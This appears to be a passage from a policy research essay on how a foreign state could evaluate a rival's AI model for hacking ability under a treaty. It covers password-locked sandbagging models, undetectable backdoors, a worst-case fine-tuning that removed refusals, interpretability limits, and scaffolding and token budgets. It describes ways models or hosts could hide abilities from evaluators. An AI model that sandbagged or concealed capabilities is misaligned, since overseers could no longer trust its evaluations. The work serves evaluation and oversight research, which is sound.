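Access to activations can also help with behaviour so rare that sampling would miss it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the probability that a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for such inputs directly often find none and return an estimate of zero, which an evaluator might mistake for proof of safety.

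Their own method works on activations and breaks one very unlikely event into a series of likelier ones:

1. Start with a large set of activations typical of the chosen inputs.
2. Score each one by how close it brings the target token to being the top choice.
3. Discard those below a threshold, and note the share that remains.
4. Replace the discarded ones with copies of the survivors, each slightly altered but kept close to what is typical for the model.
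5. Repeat with a higher threshold until the target token comes out on top.

The estimate is the product of the shares, p_1 × p_2 × … × p_K. If one activation in ten survives each of eight rounds, the estimated chance is one in 100 million, although no round involved an event rarer than one in ten.

An older method splits each activation into a part that affects the target token and a remainder, then pairs every such part with every remainder, so 10,000 activations give 100 million combinations. It wrongly treats the two parts as independent, so it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Parulekar and Liu's method was more accurate on two of the three models they tested and about equal on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the older method could do better. An evaluator looking for a dangerous ability may therefore prefer the older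 method, though it produces more false alarms.

These experiments are very different from a test of hacking, because the models had between one and four layers and the rare event was a single token. Like the forecasts from log-probabilities, the estimate applies only to the kind of input the evaluator specified, so it can miss an ability that a password unlocks. Real text might also never produce the altered activations.

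### When the evaluator has no correct demonstrations

Fine-tuning worked best when the evaluator could show the model correct solutions. These may be hard to get for a dangerous ability. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview surpassed all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, so few governments would have many people able to write demonstrations at that level. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no agreed correct answer. Taylor and colleagues add that models that reason in writing often develop their own style, and training on another model's solutions could disrupt it.

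An evaluator who can recognise a good answer, but not write one, can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its successful attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues used a version they call expert iteration. The password-locked model attempted 640 problems, they trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times. The method worked well for code when the model already gave some correct answers without its password. It did far worse for mathematics, where the model started from a much lower level.

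Fifty rounds of 640 attempts make 32,000 answers. If the model's chance of a correct answer is one in a million, and it has not yet learned anything, there is about a 3% chance that at least one of those answers is correct. Without a correct answer to reward, the training cannot improve the model. A host could make its model fail this consistently, and a model holding back on its own initiative might too.

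A state with a weaker AI program could use its own model to write the demonstrations, though they would contain mistakes. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this with solutions from an older model, Llama-7B. The locked models then did better than Llama-7B, possibly because a strong model can't easily be trained to copy all of a weaker model's mistakes, but they often did much worse than they could with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this shortfall also weakens conclusions from some real evaluations. For example, Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude.

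*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studies an evaluator whose own model is weaker than the one being tested. The task was to find security flaws in short pieces of code. The evaluator's model found 8% of the harder flaws, and an honest version of the stronger model found 71%. A password-locked version of the stronger model found fewer than 1% without its password, but 61% after two steps of training on the weaker model's answers, nearly all of which were wrong.

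The same two steps reduced the honest model's score from 71% to 24%. So training on poor answers can restore a hidden ability or damage one that was never hidden, and the evaluator does not know in advance which kind of model it has. The evaluator should test the model before and after training and keep the higher score, which would be 71% for the honest model and 61% for the locked one.

Finke and colleagues, who knew the planned elicitation methods in advance, also built a model from which none of those methods recovered more than 8% of the harder flaws, although much longer training recovered 40%. A host could prepare a model in the same way. The evaluator could respond by training for longer, but that also damages models. With no password to check against, the evaluator also could not tell how much of the ability was still missing.

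## Would a full copy of the weights settle the question?

In principle, an evaluator with de facto white-box access can already run any analysis that a copy of the weights would allow, but the host still sets the conditions. If the evaluator has its own copy, the host can't hurry the tests, watch them or end them.

A recent test by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, shows how restrictive a host's conditions can be. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received access to the OpenAI model on 26 October and delivered its final report 18 days later. During that time, it told OpenAI that an early variant rarely refused one kind of harmful request, and OpenAI supplied new variants. This was good for safety, but it left SecureBio a week with the versions OpenAI was preparing to launch. An evaluator with a full copy of the weights would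 have no such deadline, and the model would not change during the evaluation.

The evaluator can also keep its test tasks secret, because it runs them on its own computers. It calculates the log-probabilities and activations itself, so it doesn't have to trust an interface to report them accurately. It can retrain the model as often as its budget allows, start again from the original weights if training damages the model, and repeat the whole test when better methods appear.

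A full copy would leave some doubts. The evaluator can check the copy against the host's public service, but the host may secretly have a stronger model. The host can also keep training its own version after handing over the copy.

### OpenAI's attempt to find a ceiling

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so it has good reason to find out beforehand the most that anyone could do with them. OpenAI tried to do this before it released gpt-oss-120b by fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

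They imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. To play the part, they used OpenAI's most effective methods of reinforcement learning:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused.
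2. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions from public and internal collections. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find.
3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and a browser, and blocked the websites that contained solutions.

They compared the results with three open-weight Chinese models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, whose weights are not public. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold in both areas. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

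Fine-tuning made a large difference on some biology tests. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned version fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the four open-weight models, but Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the others, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get from them.

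The hacking results hardly changed. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Three other elicitation methods each added no more than four percentage points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in either area.

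### A ceiling for whom?

Even with the weights, an evaluator can try only some of the feasible methods that define a model's capability, C. Let C_E be the best result the evaluator can get with its own skill, data and budget, and C_H the best result the host can get. The evaluator measures C_E but wants to know C_H. Its result is a ceiling on the host only if

C_E ≥ C_H

OpenAI could reasonably claim that its effort matched or exceeded that of the attacker it had in mind, but a foreign evaluator usually cannot claim to match the host's effort. OpenAI's imagined attacker could not train a gpt-oss-level model from scratch, whereas the host has normally trained the model under test itself. Most of the hacking failures were also general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach, which a host with a large training program might be able to correct.

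Wallace and colleagues list several reasons their estimate could be too low. Their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolding. OpenAI had also removed some hazardous material from the model's original training data, and an attacker might gain more by putting it back than by reinforcement learning. They estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges with 367 attempts at each, which may be practical for a well-funded team searching published code for flaws.

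METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the study's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR counted eight. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether a better-resourced group could make the model more dangerous. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High capability in biology and chemistry but did not disclose them, so an outsider cannot check how far below those thresholds the model was.

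A foreign evaluator with a weaker AI program would also struggle to repeat the study. It might have neither OpenAI's training methods nor a model like o3 to help produce the data.

Tests of open-weight models in 2026 have similar limits. In July, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), the assessment came out four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. Anyone who obtains the weights can fine-tune the model, so 32.2% is a lower bound on the performance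 they could get from it.

Even if an ability is absent from the weights, someone may be able to add it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) examines protein models whose developers left hazardous material out of the training data. The filtering weakened the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but fine-tuning could sometimes undo the effect. An evaluator with a copy should therefore report both whether the ability was there at the start and how much training and data it took to produce it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that tests of open-weight models need a more detailed description of the people who might misuse them, and a treaty test would need the same kind of description of the host.

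### Can a model hide something from an evaluator who has the weights?

So far, the obstacle has been the evaluator's limited resources, but cryptography suggests a more basic one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer, such as a program that approves or rejects loans for a bank. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by changing a few details of the application.

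They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most as a power of the model's size. If the customer can only query the model, the company can hide such a backdoor in any classifier. If the customer has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model. One is random Fourier features, a method that transforms the data at random and trains only on the result. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights.

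Three later papers extend the result for evaluators who have the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends it to language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers image classifiers of the kinds used in practice. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers a restricted class of deep networks.

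| Source | Models covered | What the hiding depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random Fourier features; random networks with one hidden layer | Certain problems about lattices and noisy data being hard to solve |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* | Language models and other networks whose honest training ends with obfuscation | One-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation both existing |
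| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers | A problem about noisy data being hard to solve |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on the later layers | No hardness assumption |

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can tell how. The language-model result applies only if the honest version of the model has also been obfuscated, and ordinary language models have not been. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the technique is far too inefficient for practical use. A treaty could also require the host to hand over the weights in their ordinary form, so that supplying an obfuscated model would itself be a breach.

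The backdoors in the other three papers are also much simpler than a hidden ability to hack. They change how a classifier labels an input, or make two very different inputs produce nearly the same output. None of these proofs shows that a host could hide a complex skill in an ordinary language model from someone who has the weights. But they do rule out a general guarantee that inspecting the weights will reveal whatever a developer has planted.

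*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) describes a similar limit for defenders. A defender with limited computing power cannot defend against backdoors in classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation. For some simpler classes, defending against a backdoor is easier than learning the function.

A host would more likely hide an ability by training on examples, as researchers did with the password-locked models. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this method cannot give the host a cryptographic advantage if the secret enters the training only through the labels on the examples. Training can install a rule for recognising triggers only if the model can learn that rule from the examples. An evaluator with the weights and as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four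 language models, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn and both failed when it was hard.

This helps an evaluator who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from a defector or a leak. An evaluator without examples still has to find the password, and Kaneko's proof provides no method for finding it, or even for telling that there is one.

### Removing a backdoor is not the same as revealing it

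The impossibility proofs describe worst cases. An evaluator with the weights can also change the model, and further training might destroy a backdoor that nobody can find. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors hidden from queries can survive such training. They left open whether backdoors hidden from an evaluator with the weights could also be made to survive it. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, fine-tuning weakened the backdoor only in some cases.

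*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with Qwen3-8B, a small language model working as an agent. The defender, who did not know the original trigger, trained a second backdoor with its own trigger into the model, then trained the model to ignore that trigger. Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all of the rest. When the model had several original backdoors, the first step erased only about 36%.

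*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 paper, proves that a defender can sometimes remove or weaken a backdoor without detecting it, even with queries alone. The proof applies only to tasks whose correct answers have a regular structure, and hacking probably isn't one of them.

Removal is enough for a company that wants to use the model safely, but it helps a foreign evaluator much less, because cleaning the evaluator's copy leaves the host's unchanged. If the training erases a hidden hacking skill along with its trigger, the evaluator will test a weaker model than the one the host has. The evaluator needs training that makes the skill appear without the trigger, as a single correct demonstration did for both sandbagging models in the UK auditing game. That kind of training might fail if the skill were stored in a form that only the key could unlock,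 but none of the papers above achieves this for a skill as complex as hacking.

### Can interpretability show that an ability is absent?

Interpretability research tries to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. If an evaluator understood everything a model computes, it could look for the parts that make hacking possible and report if they were missing, without relying on the model's cooperation or on finding the right prompt.

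Current methods are a long way from this. Barez, Wu and colleagues warn in their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that these methods explain only a fraction of what a model does. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it has no mechanism for deception, when the mechanism could be in the other 70%. Suppose the team initially put the probability of such a mechanism at 50%, thought it equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and was certain to recognise it on examining it. Finding nothing in 30% of the model would lower the probability only to 41%. Finding nothing in 90% would lower it to 9%, but researchers cannot yet reliably measure what share they have examined.

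The mechanism is also hard to recognise. A team that checks the thousand sparse-autoencoder features that seem most relevant to deception could miss others that have harmless descriptions but can still contribute to deceptive behaviour. This would probably be a bigger problem for hacking, because finding flaws in software takes much of the same knowledge as repairing them. Any good programming model would be expected to have a feature that responds to memory errors, for example.

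Explanations that look complete can also turn out to be wrong. In 2023, researchers proposed an account of how small networks learn a type of mathematical operation. A second team argued in 2024 that the account was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both accounts were missing something. This happened even though the networks were tiny compared with a language model and the researchers knew exactly what task the networks performed.

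Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they examined and limit their claims to it. For example, a team could report that it found no deception mechanism among the 10% of components that most affected the output, rather than that the model had none. A foreign evaluator could limit its claims about hacking in the same way, but a treaty cap requires a claim about the whole model.

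Interpretability can still help an evaluator find an ability. An unusual feature may suggest what to test or which part of the model to retrain, and a successful test then shows the least the model can do, like any other successful test. But the gains are uncertain. The survey cites 2026 experiments in which AI agents auditing other models did not clearly improve when given tools for reading those models' internals. For now, an evaluator with a full copy would do better to spend most of its effort on fine-tuning.

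## How much of a capability lies outside the weights?

A model's weights alone can only turn text into probabilities for the next token. To break into a server, the model also needs software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. Two teams with identical weights can therefore get different results if one has better software or can afford to run the model for longer.

### What surrounds the model

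The simplest scaffolding for a hacking test works as a loop:

1. The scaffold gives the model the task and a list of tools, such as a command line.
2. The model writes some reasoning and a command.
3. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text and calls the model again.
4. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its inference budget.

Each pass adds text, and a model can read only a limited amount at once. So on a long task, the scaffold has to replace older text with a summary or store notes in files. More elaborate scaffolds run several copies of the model, with one planning, others working on separate parts and another checking the results. The copies all have the same weights, but together they use many more tokens than a single copy would.

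*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much such additions improve a model. It covered tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. For each technique, it estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights and tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so on these questions the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

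Most of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Any fine-tuning they needed usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, though some techniques made the model 100 times as expensive to run. The figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers and each applies only to certain tasks. Some also include the effect of changing the weights, since Toolformer's developers fine-tuned it to use tools.

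Many of the techniques worked only on models that were large enough, so no single figure can describe the share of a capability that lies outside the weights. Suppose a better scaffold raises a weak model's success rate from 5% to 8% and a strong model's from 20% to 60%. The strong model's 40-point gain depends on both the scaffold and the weights.

### Repeated attempts

An evaluator can also run the model repeatedly. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an over 99% chance in 500. At $10 an attempt, 500 attempts cost $5,000.

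Making many attempts helps an attacker only if someone can recognise the successful one. A hacker usually can, but a wrong design for a weapon may look as good as a correct one. Suppose that, on average, one attempt in 100 is correct, and that a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. About six of 100 attempts will pass, so an attacker who can act on only one of them has about a 17% chance of choosing a correct answer. Running 500 attempts does not improve that chance, because the number of wrong answers that pass grows as fast as the number of correct ones.

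The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But an average success rate of 1% over many tasks could mean that the model always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the others, in which case more attempts at each task would not raise the rate.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), 2026) compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, the ten attempts raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse than with one long attempt.

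The same experiments show how much recognising success matters. Letting models submit answers repeatedly within one attempt added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. The researchers gave credit if any submission was correct, so even the 9-point gain depends on someone being able to pick out the right answer afterwards.

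### Larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues also tested the effect of allowing many more tokens than usual. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models the same simple scaffold and ran each task ten times, half of them with feedback on whether answers were correct. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget from its usual level (or the top of the usual range) to the level they tested.

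| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Tested budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

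The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. HealthBench scores hardly improved even with more than 600 times the usual token budget, so extra tokens do not help with every task.

Larger token budgets help with hacking. McFadyen and colleagues drew on earlier AISI tests of ten models on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 5 million would have recorded failures on all of these tasks.

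AISI has also built a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on this network and a simulated industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special technical skill from the operator. Each tenfold increase in tokens brought a similar improvement, with no sign of a plateau.

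The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, reached a more cautious conclusion. Its paper *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off after a certain number of tokens in every release period it examined. A model trained with a tenth of the computation needed about 25 times as much inference to keep up, and models with more training did better at every inference budget. The results may differ from AISI's because the tasks were different. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

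Let C(b) be the highest success rate that any method can get from a model with a budget of b per task. C(b) cannot fall as b rises, because a user can leave part of the budget unused. A score at one budget is therefore a lower bound on C(b) at every larger budget. A success rate that stops rising with budget under one scaffold may rise again under another.

### Time horizons

Researchers often summarise a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time (or, in a stricter version, 80% of the time). They measure a task's length by how long a skilled person would take to do it.

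Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the leading models' 80% horizon on AISI's hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes an agent millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions, so a token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. The larger budget also makes the past year's trend about 60% steeper. A foreign evaluator with a small budget could therefore underestimate both a rival's current model and the speed of its progress.

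AISI has nevertheless used the 2.5 million cap to compare models, while acknowledging that the cap understates what they can do. Without it, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to estimate a horizon from these tasks.

METR has responded to the same problem by adding longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do less well on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

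Long tasks are difficult to calibrate because someone has to measure how long people take to do them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and uses estimates for the others. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million.

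Errors in the human times carry over to the models' horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value of a measured 8-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 3.5 to 18 hours. The choice of statistical model also affects the horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

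The doubling time is more reliable, since it changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In a treaty, time horizons would be more reliable for tracking a trend under a fixed protocol than for setting a cap of, say, 8 hours.

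### Why results expire

A test with a limited budget also goes out of date as AI gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a study by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

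If a state's best models fail a task at $100 per attempt, at this rate $100 will buy performance a year later that would have cost $1,300 at the time of the test. Evaluators can allow for this by testing at a higher budget than they expect an attacker to have. A tenfold margin would last about 11 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall in price, of 5- to 10-fold a year, in which case the same margin would last 12 to 17 months.

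The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye estimate that it initially falls 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold two years later. If hacking followed the same pattern, an attack that cost $100,000 when it first became possible might cost about $1,300 a year later. Epoch AI's benchmarks did not include hacking, so this is only a guide.

The 13-fold figure compares the cheapest model available at each date, so much of the fall can come from new models. Someone who keeps running the same weights benefits mainly from cheaper computing. Roodman and Bye find that the price of computing falls only about a sixth as fast, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. Better software for running models would reduce that person's costs further. A finding that a particular model failed a test therefore stays valid for longer than a conclusion about what a state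 or a criminal could do with a given sum of money.

### How a foreign evaluator can go wrong

An evaluator who has the weights but not the host's scaffold is likely to underestimate what the host can do. The host may have spent years improving its scaffold for this family of models, while the evaluator starts with a general-purpose one. GPT-4 Turbo's jump in score with new scaffolding shows how large the error can be.

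Money is a smaller obstacle for a state, at least for testing. Running 71 exercises five times each at 50 million tokens would take at most about 18 billion tokens, or $89,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. AISI mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program, which would have taken an engineer weeks. At the same price, 500 attempts using a billion tokens each would cost $2.5 million.

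But an evaluator with its own copy of the weights needs chips to run the model, and the host may have far more of them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, China, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Either site could run an ordinary evaluation, but the larger one could run many more agents at once against real targets. An evaluator could therefore test a single agent accurately and still not know how much damage the host could do with all of them.

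An evaluator with query access to a finished product can overestimate what the weights can do on their own. Suppose the product breaks into a practice server after looking up the flaw in the host's private database of exploits. This shows that the product can carry out the attack, but someone who stole only the weights might not be able to repeat it. Filters can have the reverse effect and make the model look weaker or more cautious than it is.

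The evaluator can reduce this confusion by repeating the test with one component switched off at a time. If the success rate falls from 60% to 20% without the database, the weights and the remaining software can still succeed at least 20% of the time. As with filters, the evaluator has to trust the host to switch the component off.

Whether the evaluator needs to separate the components depends on what it wants to learn. A state that fears an attack by the host should test the complete system, since the host would use all of it. A state worried about theft should test the weights with the software a thief could build. A treaty that caps only the bare model's capabilities would let the host pass the test and then put the tools back.

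### Four ways to narrow the gap

**The evaluator builds its own scaffold.** This keeps the test tasks secret if the evaluator also runs the model, and lets it compare many models in the same way. It works best where a simple scaffold with a large budget already does well, as in AISI's simulated attacks. McFadyen and colleagues still treat results from their own simple scaffold as a lower bound. The evaluator will need time to adapt its scaffold to an unfamiliar model, and even then it cannot tell how far that scaffold falls short of the host's.

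**The host supplies its best scaffold.** This could save the evaluator months of work, but a host can hand over an old version to make its model look weak, or hide a second model or stored answers in the software to make it look strong. The evaluator should inspect the code, run its own scaffold too and keep the higher score. If its own scaffold scores higher, the host probably did not supply its best. The host also gives away valuable engineering, which a rival could use with its own models.

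**The host runs the tests while the evaluator watches.** The host's engineers have the most experience with the model, and they can keep their scaffold secret. Observers can check that the engineers used the agreed tasks, tools and budget, but not that they tried their hardest. This arrangement suits a host that wants to show how capable its model is. If the tests are meant to enforce a treaty cap, the host has a reason to hold back, because it would suffer from any violation its engineers found. The host also learns the test tasks.

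**The parties agree on a fixed budget.** This makes results comparable between countries and over time. Besides the number of tokens, the agreement has to cover the tools, the number of attempts and whether the model is told when an answer is wrong, because these also affect scores. A token limit treats cheap and expensive models alike, while a dollar limit buys more each year. The host could also train its model to waste tokens, so that it runs out before finishing the hardest tasks.

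The host can use as much computation as it likes after the test, so a result at a fixed budget doesn't put an upper limit on what the host can do with the model. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range and reporting the whole curve. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", above which extra computation no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. Two rivals could sensibly combine a shared protocol for tracking progress with a separate test in which the evaluator may use any scaffold and a much larger budget.

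### What the host should disclose

The most useful outside-the-box information here is the host's best result on comparable tasks, along with the scaffold, tools, number of attempts and token budget behind it. If the host reports 70% and the evaluator has reached only 40%, the evaluator knows that its elicitation is inadequate and can investigate whether the difference comes from the software, the budget or, as Charnock and colleagues suggest checking, a fine-tuned version of the model. Under a cap, a low reported score deserves much less trust than a high one, which is fairly credible because it counts against the host.

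Disclosure by companies has helped evaluators. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered during the evaluation of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's capabilities were not misleading.

The evaluator may still be unable to share the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. A host state would have the same concern about its scaffolds and internal results, and a foreign evaluator works for the government the host would least want to help.

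## Can internal access be given without handing over the weights?

De facto white-box access would give a foreign evaluator many of the benefits of a full copy without letting it take the weights away. Researchers have proposed several ways to provide it. The table lists them roughly from most to least trust required between the two sides.

| Design | Where the test runs | What the evaluator must trust | What the host must trust |
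|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | The host's servers | The host | Its own limits on what the interface returns |
| Supervised room | Computers that the evaluator controls or can cross-check, under the host's watch | Its own computers and guards | Shielding, searches and limits on outgoing data |
| Secure enclave | A protected part of a processor, in anyone's data center | The chip maker and whoever has the machine | The same |
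| Zero-knowledge proof | The host's servers | Cryptography | Cryptography |
| Joint data center | A site that both states have inspected | The joint inspection | The joint inspection |

### Running an outsider's code on a hosted model

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, propose giving outside researchers "minimal sufficient access", which is enough for their research but spreads the model's abilities as little as possible. A research interface can provide this by running the researchers' code alongside the model and returning only the results.

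The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, already works this way for models with public weights. Researchers write their experiments with a program called NNsight. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give an example in which a researcher changes three numbers inside Llama-3.1-8B while it completes the sentence "The truth is the":

1. The researcher writes a few lines of code that set three activations in one layer to 10 and mark the model's output to be saved.
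2. NNsight converts the code into a file that lists the operations and how they connect, and sends the file to NDIF.
3. NDIF passes the file to the computers that hold the model. If the model is very large, each computer holds only a slice of the weights.
4. The computers run the model on the prompt and change the three activations when the calculation reaches that layer.
5. NDIF returns only the values the researcher marked. The change reverses the meaning of the output, for example from "truth" to "lie".

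An evaluator could use the same method to run a probe, calculate gradients or train the model. NDIF does not offer closed models, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adapt the system for such models.

The host runs everything, so it can read the foreign evaluator's test tasks and change the numbers before returning them.

### How much data can safely leave?

An interface also needs a limit on what it sends back. Suppose a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, which is about 1 terabyte. For one token, the activations at one point in the model are a list of 16,384 numbers at two bytes each, or about 32 kilobytes. If the host lets the evaluator take away 10 gigabytes, that allows

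10 GB / 32 KB ≈ 300,000 activation vectors

or 1% of the size of the weights.

This is not much for an evaluator. Saving the activations at just one point in the model for every token of a 50-million-token hacking attempt would take 1.6 terabytes, more than the weights.

It could still be too much for the host, because raw activations can disclose weights. Many steps in a model multiply a list of numbers x by a fixed matrix of weights W:

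y = Wx

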